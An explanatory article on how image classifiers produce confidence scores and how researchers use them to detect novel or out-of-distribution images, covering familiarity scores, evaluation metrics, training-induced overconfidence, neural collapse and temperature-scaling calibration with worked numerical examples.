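# Classifier confidence on familiar images and the recognition of novel ones

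## What do confidence, a familiar image and a novel image mean?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list. Most are neural networks, which engineers train on a large set of labelled photographs by adjusting the network's weights until its outputs match the labels. For each new picture, the trained network outputs a number between 0 and 1 for every class, and the largest number is the classifier's confidence. On pictures that resemble the training photographs, confidence is usually high and the chosen class is usually right.

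A score of 0.98 for "cat" does not mean that the classifier can recognise cats in general, or that an animal missing from the list would have scored lower. The same classifier might label a charcoal drawing of the cat "dog". That would be a failure of robust recognition, the ability to name a known object correctly even when it looks unfamiliar. Or it might output 0.98 for "cat" when the picture shows a fox, which would be a failure of novelty detection, the ability to flag that an object belongs to none of the known classes. For about a decade, researchers in several communities have studied how confidence relates to these two abilities, using terms that overlap and sometimes conflict.

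### From pixels to confidence

Suppose a classifier has only two classes, cat and dog, and is given a photograph of a tabby on a sofa. The network receives the photograph as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue. Each layer recombines the numbers from the layer before, and the layer just before the class scores outputs the features. Real networks have hundreds or thousands of features, few of which have a clear meaning, but this one has two. The first is large when the ears are pointed, and the second is large when the muzzle is long. For the tabby, their values are 3 and 1.

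The final layer turns the features into one raw score per class, the logit. In the notation of Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, with $f(x)$ for the features of image $x$, the logit of class $c$ is

$$z_c = w_c^\top f(x) + b_c$$

where $w_c$ holds one weight per feature and $b_c$ is a constant. Let the cat weights be 1.5 and −0.5, the dog weights 0 and 1, and both constants 0. The cat logit is then 1.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 4, and the dog logit is 1.

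Logits can take any value. The softmax function converts them into positive numbers that add up to 1:

$$p(c \mid x) = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

For the tabby, "cat" gets $e^4/(e^4+e^1)$, which is 0.95. That is the confidence.

The exponential in this formula grows fast, so a modest lead in the logits becomes a large lead in the probabilities. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) gives this as the reason softmax outputs are so often near-certain. In the paper, a classifier of handwritten digits had an average confidence of 91% on random noise.

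Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the confidence, because the extra factor cancels between numerator and denominator. If the tabby's logits had been 1 and −2 instead of 4 and 1, the confidence would still have been 0.95. With two classes, confidence depends only on the gap between the logits. Training widens that gap on the training photographs, but a wide gap can come from strong evidence for a cat, or from weak evidence for a cat and even weaker evidence for a dog.

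### Three questions for one number

People use confidence values to answer at least three questions. The first, which the softmax was built to answer, is which known class fits the image best. The classifier picks the class with the largest logit. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2015) showed a network that classified a picture of rocks as "baseball". The network had no output for "none of these", so it had to choose one of its known classes.

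Confidence gives the probability that a label is correct if the classifier is calibrated, meaning that among all the pictures with confidence $p$, a share $p$ has the right label. For example, eight in ten of the pictures with confidence 0.8 would be labelled correctly. Calibration depends on the population of pictures, so a classifier that is well calibrated on pet photographs may not be on drawings. Even on ordinary test images, the raw number can mislead. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that wrong answers had an average confidence of 66% on CIFAR-100, a set of small colour photographs in 100 classes, and 86% on the handwritten digits of MNIST. Right answers tended to have higher confidence than wrong ones, so comparing confidences between pictures worked better than reading any single confidence as the probability of being right.

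Whether an object belongs to any known class is a separate question from which known class it belongs to. *Open-Set Recognition* (Vaze, Han and colleagues, 2021) writes the classifier's output as $p(y \mid x, y \in \mathcal{C})$, where $x$ is the image, $y$ is the label and $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of known classes. The softmax assumes that one of the known classes is right and divides a total probability of 1 among them, even if the image shows a fox and fox is not a known class. Testing that assumption requires a second quantity, a score for whether the image belongs to any known class, which the paper writes as $\mathcal{S}(y \in \mathcal{C} \mid x)$.

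Many researchers use the confidence itself as this second quantity, hoping that an unknown object will spread the probability over several classes. Bendale and Boult objected that a threshold on confidence rejects uncertain predictions, and that only a small fraction of unknown inputs produce them. Ten years later Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) generalized the objection in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They separate label uncertainty (which known class is it?) from OOD uncertainty (does the picture come from the training distribution at all?), and either can be high while the other is low. A photograph of a cat and a dog in one basket may get a confidence near 0.5 although everything in it is familiar. In their example, a classifier of cats and dogs may give an airplane high confidence if the picture contains whatever separates cats from dogs.

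Vaze and colleagues are more hopeful. On the standard small benchmarks, they found a correlation of 0.95 between a classifier's accuracy on known classes and its success in separating known classes from unknown ones. But they measured this correlation across trained classifiers and sets of classes, so a very accurate classifier could still be confidently wrong about a particular fox.

### New in class, new in appearance, or new in both

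A training set is a sample from some distribution, meaning certain kinds of pictures in certain proportions. Pictures from the same distribution are in-distribution (ID), and pictures from any other are out-of-distribution (OOD). Suppose the cat and dog photographs are all colour pictures from people's homes and gardens. A new colour snapshot of a neighbour's tabby is ID. A charcoal drawing of the tabby is OOD through an appearance shift, because a known class appears in an unfamiliar form. A colour snapshot of a rabbit on the neighbour's sofa is OOD through a new-class shift, because the setting and style are familiar but rabbits are not among the training classes. A charcoal drawing of a rabbit combines both shifts.

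Most papers call the appearance shift "covariate shift" and the new-class shift "semantic shift". *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) defines covariate shift as a change in the distribution of images, $P(x)$, while the correct label for each image, $P(y \mid x)$, stays the same. For semantic shift, it requires that the training and test labels do not overlap. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) instead defines semantic shift as a change in $P(y \mid x)$ that leaves $P(x)$ the same. Hardly any shift meets this definition literally, because when a new class such as rabbits is added, the photographs are new as well as the labels. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a survey by Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), makes the same general point that a change in the labels also changes the images.

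Even a careful benchmark can therefore only approximate a pure new-class shift. ImageNet-OOD tries to do so by drawing its new classes from the same source as the old ones. The usual training set in this field, ImageNet-1K, has 1,000 classes and is part of a much larger database, ImageNet-21K. ImageNet-OOD uses 637 other classes from that database, and 20 hours of manual checking went into making sure that people could tell them apart from the original 1,000. Much had to be removed. For example, a viola looks like a violin unless the two are side by side, and nearly every picture labelled "aqualung" shows a scuba diver, which is already one of the 1,000 classes.

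They also ran into a harder problem, which checking cannot remove. The labels alone do not determine which rule the network has learned. For example, if a classifier has the classes dog and vehicle, a cat is a new class according to that list. But the training photographs fit the rule "animal or vehicle" just as well as "dog or vehicle", and under the broader rule a cat is only an unusual-looking animal.

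### Resemblance depends on the measure

"Resembles the training data" has the same trouble, as there are several ways to measure resemblance and they disagree.

Comparing pixels is an unreliable way to judge whether an image is familiar. Moving a photograph slightly to the left changes most of its pixel values, though no person would call the result unfamiliar. An image can also be very close to a familiar one in pixels and still mislead a network. Bendale and Boult show a picture of a hammerhead shark that a network labelled "scuba diver" after nearly invisible changes to its pixels. They concluded that distance from the training data should be measured inside the network, where related classes respond together and the altered picture stands out.

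Measuring familiarity by the classifier's own features has a different problem, because a novel image can then count as familiar. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then gave it pictures of dogs. The features of the dogs largely overlapped with those of the cats, because nothing in the training task had required the network to tell the two animals apart.

A third option is to measure familiarity using the features of another network. The ImageNet-OOD study used a network trained without labels on a separate photo collection, and measured each picture's distance to the closest ImageNet-1K picture. Vaze and colleagues instead used the meaning of the classes, sorting unknown classes into "Easy" and "Hard" by how closely they are related to the known ones. These measures can disagree. A charcoal drawing of a tabby is far from the training photographs in pixels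 but belongs to a known class. If a classifier was trained only on dogs, a photograph of a wolf may well be close to the training photographs in pixels but belong to an unknown class. Any claim that a classifier is confident on familiar images therefore needs to include the measure of familiarity used.

An image can also resemble the training images in just one part. Suppose that most cats in the training photographs lie on sofas and most dogs stand on grass. The shape of a dog's muzzle is a core feature, a visual cue that belongs to the object the label names. The grass is a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but does not belong to the object. (Here "feature" means something visible in the picture, while the features of a network are numbers.) Either cue can raise the dog logit, and the confidence value does not show which one did. In a photograph of a cat on a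 lawn, the core features support the label "cat" but the grass supports "dog". A photograph of a football on a lawn is a spurious OOD image because it contains the shortcut but no object from a known class.

A classifier that avoids shortcuts can still fail to detect novel images, because the core features of one class may also appear in another. Cats and foxes both have pointed ears, so a classifier that ignores shortcuts such as sofas and relies only on ears could label a fox "cat" with high confidence.

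### Four familiarity scores

To detect novelty, researchers compute one number per picture and compare it with a threshold. In *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks*, Enevoldsen, Gundersen and colleagues (2023) call this number a familiarity score when high values indicate a known class. They call the two possible mistakes false familiarity, when an unknown object scores above the threshold, and false novelty, when a known object scores below it.

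The oldest of the four common scores is the confidence itself, under the name maximum softmax probability (MSP):

$$s_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_c \, p(c \mid x)$$

Hendrycks and Gimpel made a threshold on softmax outputs the standard baseline, though Bendale and Boult had used one for comparison the year before. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits Hendrycks and Gimpel's paper with coining the phrase "out-of-distribution detection".

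The maximum logit skips the softmax:

$$s_{\text{logit}}(x) = \max_c \, z_c$$

Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, proposed using the largest logit because confidence can be low even for ordinary pictures when many classes look alike. In ImageNet-1K, which has 1,000 classes, several similar classes can share the probability for a picture, but its largest logit can still be high.

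Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, combine all the logits into a quantity that they call energy. Familiar pictures should have low energy, so the familiarity score is its negative. In the plainest version, with their scaling parameter set to 1, it reads

$$s_{\text{energy}}(x) = -E(x) = \log \sum_c e^{z_c}$$

This sum is never smaller than the largest logit and exceeds it by at most the logarithm of the number of classes, so with a short list the two scores stay close. Some invented logits for the cat and dog classifier show where confidence parts from them:

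| Picture | Cat logit | Dog logit | Confidence | Maximum logit | Negative energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tabby on a sofa | 4 | 1 | 0.95 | 4 | 4.05 |
| Teapot | 1 | −2 | 0.95 | 1 | 1.05 |
| Cat and dog in a basket | 4 | 4 | 0.50 | 4 | 4.69 |
| Blank wall | −2 | −2 | 0.50 | −2 | −1.31 |

Confidence is the same for the teapot and the tabby, and for the blank wall and the basket, but the other two scores differ within each pair. Liu and colleagues give a real pair of this kind, from a network they trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. One of those photographs got a confidence of 1.0, and a picture of a house number, which belongs to none of the ten classes, got 0.99. Their negative energies were 11.19 and 7.11. The logarithm of the confidence equals the maximum logit minus the negative energy. Both terms tend to be higher for familiar pictures, so the subtraction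 removes much of the difference between familiar and novel ones.

Liu and colleagues go further and describe energy as theoretically aligned with the probability of an image under the training distribution. That seems too strong for an ordinary classifier. The usual training loss depends on the logits only through the softmax, which doesn't change when the same amount is added to all of an image's logits. The loss therefore does not directly fix the overall level of the logits, which both the energy and the maximum logit depend on. If unknown objects tend to produce low logits, that is an observed tendency of trained networks, and the loss does not rule out a cat logit of 9 for a teapot.

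Mahalanobis distance works on the features and leaves the logits aside. Lee and colleagues compute the mean feature vector $\mu_c$ of each class over the training images, along with one covariance matrix $\Sigma$, shared by all classes, which records how widely the features scatter around those means. The score is the negative squared distance to the nearest class mean, in units of that scatter:

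$$s_{\text{Maha}}(x) = \max_c \, -(f(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (f(x)-\mu_c)$$

Suppose the average cat has the tabby's features, 3 for the ears and 1 for the muzzle, and the dog mean is far away. If the ear feature typically varies by 1 and the muzzle feature by 0.25, independently, then a picture that is off by one unit in the ears scores −1, and one that is off by one unit in the muzzle scores −16. Lee and colleagues justify the method with a result from statistics. If the features of each class form a bell-shaped cloud, and all the clouds have the same shape, then the class probabilities have exactly the softmax form. The converse does not follow, so a network with a softmax need not have features in bell-shaped clouds, and the paper claims only that it might.

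The Mahalanobis score can fall when the other three scores rise. If the classifier is given a cartoon with enormous pointed ears, whose features are 6 and 1, the cat logit rises to 8.5 and the confidence to 0.999. The maximum logit and the negative energy also rise. The Mahalanobis score drops from 0 to −9 because no training cat had ears like that.

### AUROC and FPR95

Researchers compare familiarity scores by how well they separate ID from OOD pictures. Here are ten made-up scores, five of each kind:

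| | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| OOD | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.40 |

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen ID picture scores higher than a randomly chosen OOD picture. The five ID and five OOD pictures form 25 pairs. The ID pictures at 0.99 and 0.97 score higher than all five OOD pictures, those at 0.95 and 0.90 score higher than four each, and the one at 0.60 scores higher than two. The ID picture therefore scores higher in 20 of the 25 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.80. Perfect separation gives 1 and chance gives 0.5. When Li and colleagues used Mahalanobis distance to detect the dogs that overlapped with cats, the AUROC was 0.537.

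FPR95 is the share of OOD pictures that pass a threshold set to accept 95% of the ID pictures, so lower is better. With only five ID pictures, the threshold has to accept them all, so it is 0.60. Three of the five OOD pictures score at least 0.60, so FPR95 is 60%. FPR stands for false positive rate, where "positive" means ID, though some papers swap the labels. Lee and colleagues report the complement, the share of OOD pictures that the threshold rejects.

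The same change can affect the two measures quite differently. Raising the lowest ID score from 0.60 to 0.85 increases AUROC from 0.80 to 0.88 and reduces FPR95 from 60% to 20%. FPR95 depends on the familiar images with the lowest scores.

AUROC and FPR95 depend only on the order of the scores. Halving every score in the table would change neither, so a good AUROC is not evidence that the confidences are calibrated. Both measures also leave out how rare novel images are. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 images are novel and FPR95 is 60%. The threshold then flags 40 novel images and 495 familiar ones, so more than nine in ten alarms are false. Hendrycks and Gimpel also reported the area under the precision-recall curve because it takes these proportions into account.

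### What counts as an error

The same scores serve three research tasks, and the tasks disagree about which pictures a classifier should reject.

| Picture and label given | Misclassification detection | Open-set recognition | OOD detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo of a cat, "cat" | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Photo of a cat, "dog" | Reject | Accept; the wrong label lowers accuracy | Accept |
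| Drawing of a cat, "cat" | Accept | Accept | Depends on the benchmark |
| Drawing of a cat, "dog" | Reject | Accept; the wrong label lowers accuracy | Depends on the benchmark |
| Photo of a fox, any label | Reject | Reject | Reject |

Misclassification detection, which recent papers also call failure detection, concerns only whether the label is right. Hendrycks and Gimpel posed the task on ordinary test images, which contain no unknown objects such as foxes. Later versions include unknown objects, for which every available label is wrong. In open-set recognition, the classifier must label known objects correctly and reject unknown ones, and researchers usually grade labeling and rejection separately. If a cat gets the label "dog" and a high familiarity score, the wrong label lowers accuracy, but the high score counts as a success for the AUROC.

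Researchers define OOD detection differently. Hendrycks and Gimpel asked whether a picture comes from a different distribution, which covers drawings of familiar classes as well as new classes such as foxes. Vaze and colleagues define the task just as broadly and reserve the term open-set recognition for detecting new classes. Yang and colleagues say in their survey that OOD detection is also mainly about new classes, and that the two tasks are generally interchangeable for classification.

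Whether drawings count as out-of-distribution (OOD) determines which outputs a benchmark scores as correct. If they do, a classifier that labels a charcoal drawing of a tabby "cat" with a confidence of 0.97 has made a detection error, though a user who wanted robust recognition would call the same output a success. Wang and colleagues introduced a separate measure, Outlier-Aware Accuracy, to account for this tension between recognizing an object despite a shift in appearance and flagging the shift.

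## How does training make a classifier confident?

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly the outputs fit the labels. Image classifiers usually train on the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct class. If the network gives a photograph of a cat a probability of 0.95 for "cat", the loss is −log 0.95, or about 0.05. A probability of 1 would bring the loss to zero, but the softmax cannot output exactly 1 for finite logits. Some loss therefore remains even on photographs the network already labels correctly, and training can reduce it by making the network more confident.

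### Larger logits, smaller loss

For an image whose correct class is $y$, the cross-entropy loss can be written in terms of the gaps between logits:

$$L = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{k \neq y} e^{-(z_y - z_k)}\Big)$$

Suppose the correct class already has the largest logit, and every logit doubles. Each gap $z_y - z_k$ is positive and doubles too, so every exponential in the loss shrinks and the loss falls, but the predicted label stays the same. *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2022) uses this argument to explain why networks become overconfident.

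Scaling has the opposite effect on an image that the network gets wrong. Here is the tabby, with logits of 4 for cat and 1 for dog, next to another cat that the network takes for a dog, with logits of 1 and 2:

| Logits multiplied by | Tabby: confidence in "cat" | Tabby: loss | Other cat: confidence in "dog" | Other cat: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.953 | 0.049 | 0.73 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 0.998 | 0.0025 | 0.88 | 2.13 |
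| 3 | 0.9999 | 0.0001 | 0.95 | 3.05 |

Misclassified training images therefore limit how far the logits can grow before the loss starts to rise. Large networks can usually fit their training set almost perfectly. Once no training images are misclassified, every further increase in the scale of the logits lowers the loss.

For the simplest case, a linear classifier whose training classes can be separated perfectly, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that gradient descent makes the weights grow without limit, because no finite set of weights minimises the loss. The direction of the weights converges to the one with the widest margin between the classes. The growth is very slow because each step changes the gap $g$ by an amount roughly proportional to $e^{-g}$. The gap therefore grows like the logarithm of the number of steps,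 and on the hardest training images, ten times as many steps add only about 2.3 to it.

They also trained an ordinary convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 epochs, or passes through the training set, and tracked the size of its last layer of weights:

| Epoch | 50 | 400 | 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size (norm) of last-layer weights | 13.6 | 20.3 | 27.5 |
| Training error | 4% | 0.07% | 0% |
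| Error on held-out images | 12.4% | 9.1% | 8.9% |
| Loss on held-out images | 0.52 | 0.77 | 1.18 |

The last two rows show that the network labelled more of the held-out images correctly while its loss on them more than doubled. The loss rose because the network became more confident in its wrong labels for the remaining 9% or so. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found the same pattern in a 110-layer network trained on CIFAR-100. Late in training, its test error fell from 29% to 27% while its test loss got worse. In their account, the same training that improved the network's accuracy made its probabilities worse.

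The proof that the weights grow without limit covers linear classifiers and a few restricted kinds of deep network, and it assumes that nothing else restrains the weights. In practice something often does, such as weight decay, which adds a penalty proportional to the squared size of the weights. Doubling the weights quadruples that penalty but can reduce the remaining loss only slightly, so growth stops at some finite size. Label smoothing changes the targets. If a two-class network trains towards 0.95 for the correct class and 0.05 for the other, its loss is lowest at a logit gap of log 19, about 2.9, and any larger gap increases the loss. A network's confidence therefore depends on how it is trained as well as on the pictures.

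The growth also affects pictures the network never trained on, since they pass through the same weights. Wei and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 and found that the average length of its logit vectors grew during training, both for CIFAR-10 images and for photographs of house numbers.

"Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization" tests its explanation with LogitNorm, which divides each logit vector by its length during training so that the network can reduce the loss only by changing the vector's direction. The paper then uses confidence as the familiarity score against six sets of OOD images. For CIFAR-10 networks, the average FPR95 fell from 49.5% to 15.7%, and classification accuracy was maintained. For CIFAR-100, it fell only from 79.8% to 58.5%, so more than half of the OOD images still passed as familiar. This is decent evidence that logit growth contributes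 to confidence on unfamiliar images, but it doesn't show exactly how much, because a network trained with a different loss also learns different features.

### How features gather by class

A logit is a product of weights and features, so it can grow through either. To reduce the loss on a cat image, gradient descent changes the earlier layers so that the features they produce move in the direction of the cat weights and away from the weights of the other classes.

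The logit needed for a given confidence depends on the number of classes. If all the other logits are 0, a confidence of 0.99 requires a logit of 6.8 with ten classes and 9.1 with ninety. Dietterich and Guyer (2022), in *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, trained the same kind of network on ten CIFAR-100 classes and then on those ten plus eighty others. The average feature value rose from 0.34 with ten classes to 0.51 with ninety. They believe the cross-entropy loss caused the increase, because minimizing it requires a very high logit for the correct class.

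Over a long training run, the features of each class also draw together. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained 480 networks, using three families of architecture and seven datasets, and kept going after the training error had practically reached zero. They named the resulting pattern neural collapse. It has four parts:

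- The features of all training images in a class converge to the class mean.
- The class means end up equally far from their common centre, with equal angles between them that are as wide as possible. Two classes point in opposite directions, three are 120 degrees apart, and a thousand are almost at right angles, since the cosine of the angle is $-1/(C-1)$ for $C$ classes.
- The weights of each class point in the same direction as its mean.
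- The label becomes simply the class with the nearest mean.

In a fully collapsed network, all training images of cats have nearly the same features, so the network assigns them nearly the same high confidence. A new cat photograph gets similar confidence if its features land near the mean for cats.

Researchers disagree about how reliably neural collapse extends to new photographs. Papyan and colleagues measured the collapse on training images and reported that accuracy on test images improved as it progressed. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that a network trained on CIFAR-10 collapsed on its training images but not on its test images. It also describes several settings in which stronger collapse in training went with worse test performance. A recent review, *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), treats neural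 collapse as an empirical pattern that depends on network size, the loss and the optimisation method. Collapse therefore explains the uniformly high confidence on the training set better than it explains confidence on new photographs.

Cross-entropy organises only the features that help tell the known classes apart. Zöngür, Hesse and Roth point out in *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) that a ResNet-50, a common network for ImageNet, has 2,048 features but only 1,000 logits. At least 1,048 dimensions of its feature space therefore have no effect on any logit. An image can differ from every training image along those dimensions without changing the classifier's confidence.

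### A cat, a dog, a half-hidden cat and a fern

A small invented classifier shows what this kind of training does to the scores. It has two classes, cat and truck, and four features: fur, whiskers, wheel and flat panel. The cat weights are (1, 1, −1, −1), the truck weights are their negatives, and there are no constants. Written out, the cat logit is

$$z_{\text{cat}} = \text{fur} + \text{whiskers} - \text{wheel} - \text{flat panel}$$

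and the truck logit is the same number with its sign reversed.

If the average training cat has the features (3, 3, 0, 0) and the average truck has (0, 0, 3, 3), the point halfway between them is 1.5 on every feature. Relative to that point, the cat mean is (1.5, 1.5, −1.5, −1.5), which is 1.5 times the cat weights, and the truck mean lies in the opposite direction. If every training image has exactly the average features of its class, the network is fully collapsed.

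A typical cat gets a cat logit of 3 + 3 − 0 − 0 = 6 and a truck logit of −6. The gap is 12, so the confidence is $1/(1+e^{-12})$, or 0.999994. The classifier then receives three other pictures. One shows a dog with plenty of fur and a few whiskers. Another shows a cat mostly hidden behind a curtain, with only some fur in view. The last shows a fern, whose fuzzy leaves slightly raise the fur feature and whose flat fronds slightly raise the panel feature.

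| Picture | Features | Maximum logit | Confidence in "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | (3, 3, 0, 0) | 6 | 0.999994 |
| Dog | (3, 1, 0, 0) | 4 | 0.9997 |
| Half-hidden cat | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.88 |
| Fern | (0.5, 0, 0, 0.2) | 0.3 | 0.65 |

A maximum-logit threshold of 0.5 would reject the fern and accept both cats, but it would also accept the dog. To reject the dog, the threshold has to be above 4, which would also reject the half-hidden cat, whose maximum logit is 1. A threshold on confidence has the same problem, because in this classifier confidence rises and falls with the maximum logit.

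The dog scores high because nothing about it counts against "cat". Fur is a core feature of the class, as are the pointed ears that cats share with foxes, but separating cats from trucks never required a feature for a long muzzle. The half-hidden cat scores low because the curtain covers most of the evidence, although everything still visible is catlike. The maximum logit measures the evidence in the picture for a known class minus the evidence against it, so an unknown object can score higher than a known one.

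Mahalanobis distance doesn't always solve the problem of the dog either. If every feature varies independently with a variance of 1, the squared distance to the cat mean is 4 for the dog and 13 for the half-hidden cat, so the dog still looks more familiar. The order can reverse if fur and whiskers tend to rise and fall together in the training pictures, as they might if many of those cats were partly hidden. With the same variances and class means, the correlation would have to exceed 0.75 for the order to reverse.

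A few features can also dominate a logit in real networks, much as fur and whiskers do here. *Shaping Parameter Contribution Patterns for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Xu and Yang, 2026) reports this pattern in a network trained on CIFAR-10.

Dietterich and Guyer tested something close to the half-hidden cat example on real photographs. They trained a classifier on eight kinds of object, including dogs, boats and trains, and held out seven others, including cats and buses, as unknown classes. The maximum logit separated known from unknown objects with an AUROC of only 0.67. When they heavily blurred the known objects and left the unknown ones sharp, the AUROC fell to 0.54, close to chance. They treat the blur as an extreme form of occlusion, which is reasonable, but a blurred dog keeps its outline, unlike a dog behind a curtain, so the result does not measure the effect of ordinary occlusion.

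### Calibration and temperature

Overconfidence on familiar images is easier to correct. Guo and colleagues made it a central topic in 2017, when they compared the confidence of then-modern networks with their accuracy. To summarise how far a classifier is from being calibrated, they used the expected calibration error (ECE). The method sorts test pictures into bins by confidence, takes the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages those differences, weighted by the number of pictures:

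$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\big|$$

where $n_m$ of the $n$ pictures fall in bin $m$. Suppose that 80 of 100 pictures have an average confidence of 0.95 and 72 of those 80 are right, an accuracy of 0.90. The other 20 have an average confidence of 0.65 and 11 are right, an accuracy of 0.55. The ECE is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.06, or 6%.

On CIFAR-100, Guo and colleagues measured an ECE of 16.5% for a 110-layer network and 4.9% for LeNet, a much smaller and older design. Calibration got worse when they made networks deeper or wider or used less weight decay. They did not claim to have shown causes, but the pattern fits the argument about logit growth, since larger networks fit the training set more easily and weight decay keeps the weights small.

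Guo and colleagues' remedy, temperature scaling, divides all the logits by one number $T$ before the softmax. This leaves the labels unchanged. A $T$ above 1 lowers every confidence by shrinking the logits, which reverses the kind of growth that cross-entropy encourages. The training images are unsuitable for choosing $T$, because once the network labels them all correctly, the loss on them keeps falling as $T$ approaches zero. Guo and colleagues therefore chose the $T$ that minimised the loss on held-out images, where the network still makes mistakes and excessive confidence in them raises the loss. This reduced the ECE of the 110-layer network from 16.5% to 1.3%, and that of a large ImageNet network from 5.5% to 1.9%.

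Those networks are now old, and several newer ones are underconfident instead. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared six networks on ImageNet and found underconfidence in the three most recent designs, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT. ConvNeXt was right on 86.2% of the images with an ECE of 9.4%, so its confidence averaged about 77% if it was too low throughout. An older Vision Transformer was less accurate, at 81.8%, but had an ECE of 3.8%. Temperature scaling reduced ConvNeXt's ECE to 1.6% and the Vision Transformer's to 2.1%.

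Cross-entropy alone would not be expected to cause underconfidence. Hekler and colleagues list architecture, large-scale pre-training, data augmentation and regularisation as possible causes, but did not separate their effects. Label smoothing is a plausible contributor because it limits how large a logit gap is useful in training. The results of *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models for Explainable Brain Tumor MRI* (2026), a study of brain scans, fit that explanation. All of its label-smoothed networks were underconfident on held-out scans, and the best temperatures were between 0.58 and 0.68, which raise confidence.

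These differences make the raw confidence of two networks hard to compare. On the same photographs, a confidence of 0.8 may correspond to quite different accuracies for ConvNeXt and a network from 2017. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) recommends temperature scaling partly because differences in overall confidence can hide other trends in calibration.

### Calibrated on which pictures?

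The definition of calibration that Guo and colleagues use is

$$P(\hat{y} = y \mid \hat{p} = p) = p$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the predicted label, $\hat{p}$ the confidence and $y$ the correct label. The probability on the left is an average over pictures drawn from one distribution, and they assume that the training, held-out and test pictures all come from it. Under that assumption calibration carries over well. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) finds that temperatures fitted on held-out data also work on test data, and concludes that calibrated confidence should remain reliable for new in-distribution data.

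Even there, the guarantee applies to groups of pictures. Suppose the classifier assigns a confidence of 0.88 to each of 100 test pictures. Eighty show an animal in plain view, and the classifier labels them all correctly. The other twenty show a half-hidden animal, and it labels eight of them correctly. In total 88 are right, so the classifier is perfectly calibrated at 0.88, although its accuracy on half-hidden animals is only 40%.

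The brain-scan study shows how much temperature scaling depends on the images used to fit the temperature. Its networks were 98–99% accurate on the held-out scans used for fitting, but the test scans were harder. Scaling reduced the ECE in eight of nine runs, but the test loss stayed the same or got slightly worse because the fitted temperatures made the networks too confident on the harder scans.

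A classifier's calibration on ID images does not tell us how confident it will be on new classes. Two classifiers can give identical outputs for every picture of a cat or a truck, while one gives dogs a confidence of 0.9997 and the other gives them 0.5. If the test set contains only cats and trucks, both classifiers have the same ECE, whether it is 0% or 20%, and adding more cat and truck pictures would not reveal the difference.

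Neither classifier can be calibrated on dogs alone. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) describes calibration methods as aligning confidence with correctness relative to the given labels. Both available labels are wrong for a dog, so accuracy is 0% at every confidence level, but confidence cannot go below 0.5 with two classes.

Adding dogs to the held-out set would not fix this. Suppose the classifier labels 900 cats and trucks correctly and 100 dogs incorrectly, all with confidence close to 1. Its accuracy is 90%, so calibrating it on this mixture requires lowering its average confidence to about 0.9. A single temperature would do that by lowering confidence on cats and trucks as well as dogs, and the right temperature would change if dogs became more common. The dog would also still get a higher confidence than the half-hidden cat. With $T = 2$, the dog's confidence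 falls from 0.9997 to 0.98 and the cat's from 0.88 to 0.73, and in a two-class network no temperature can reverse their order.

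## Which parts of an image produce the confidence?

To find out whether the muzzle or the lawn made a classifier confident that a photograph shows a dog, researchers alter the picture and check how the output changes. They hide most of the picture, give the object a different surface or background, or remove the object and leave its usual surroundings. These changes also make the picture less like the training photographs, so the classifier may be reacting to the alteration itself.

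### Fragments that suffice

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, looked for the smallest part of a picture that keeps the confidence high. Their search blanks out pixels one at a time, each time choosing the one whose loss lowers the confidence least. The few remaining pixels that are enough to keep the confidence above a chosen threshold form a sufficient subset. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, the average subset at a threshold of 0.99 covered less than 5% of the picture, or about 50 of its 1,024 pixels.

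An 18-layer network labelled 95.2% of whole test pictures correctly, and 94.8% when a search reduced each picture to its best 5% of pixels. With a random 5% of pixels, its accuracy was 10%, which is chance. Three network designs were on average slightly more confident on the fragments than on the whole pictures, by 0.012 to 0.035. This can happen because confidence depends on the evidence for a class minus the evidence against it, and the search can delete the evidence against. Four people labelled 19.2% of the fragments correctly.

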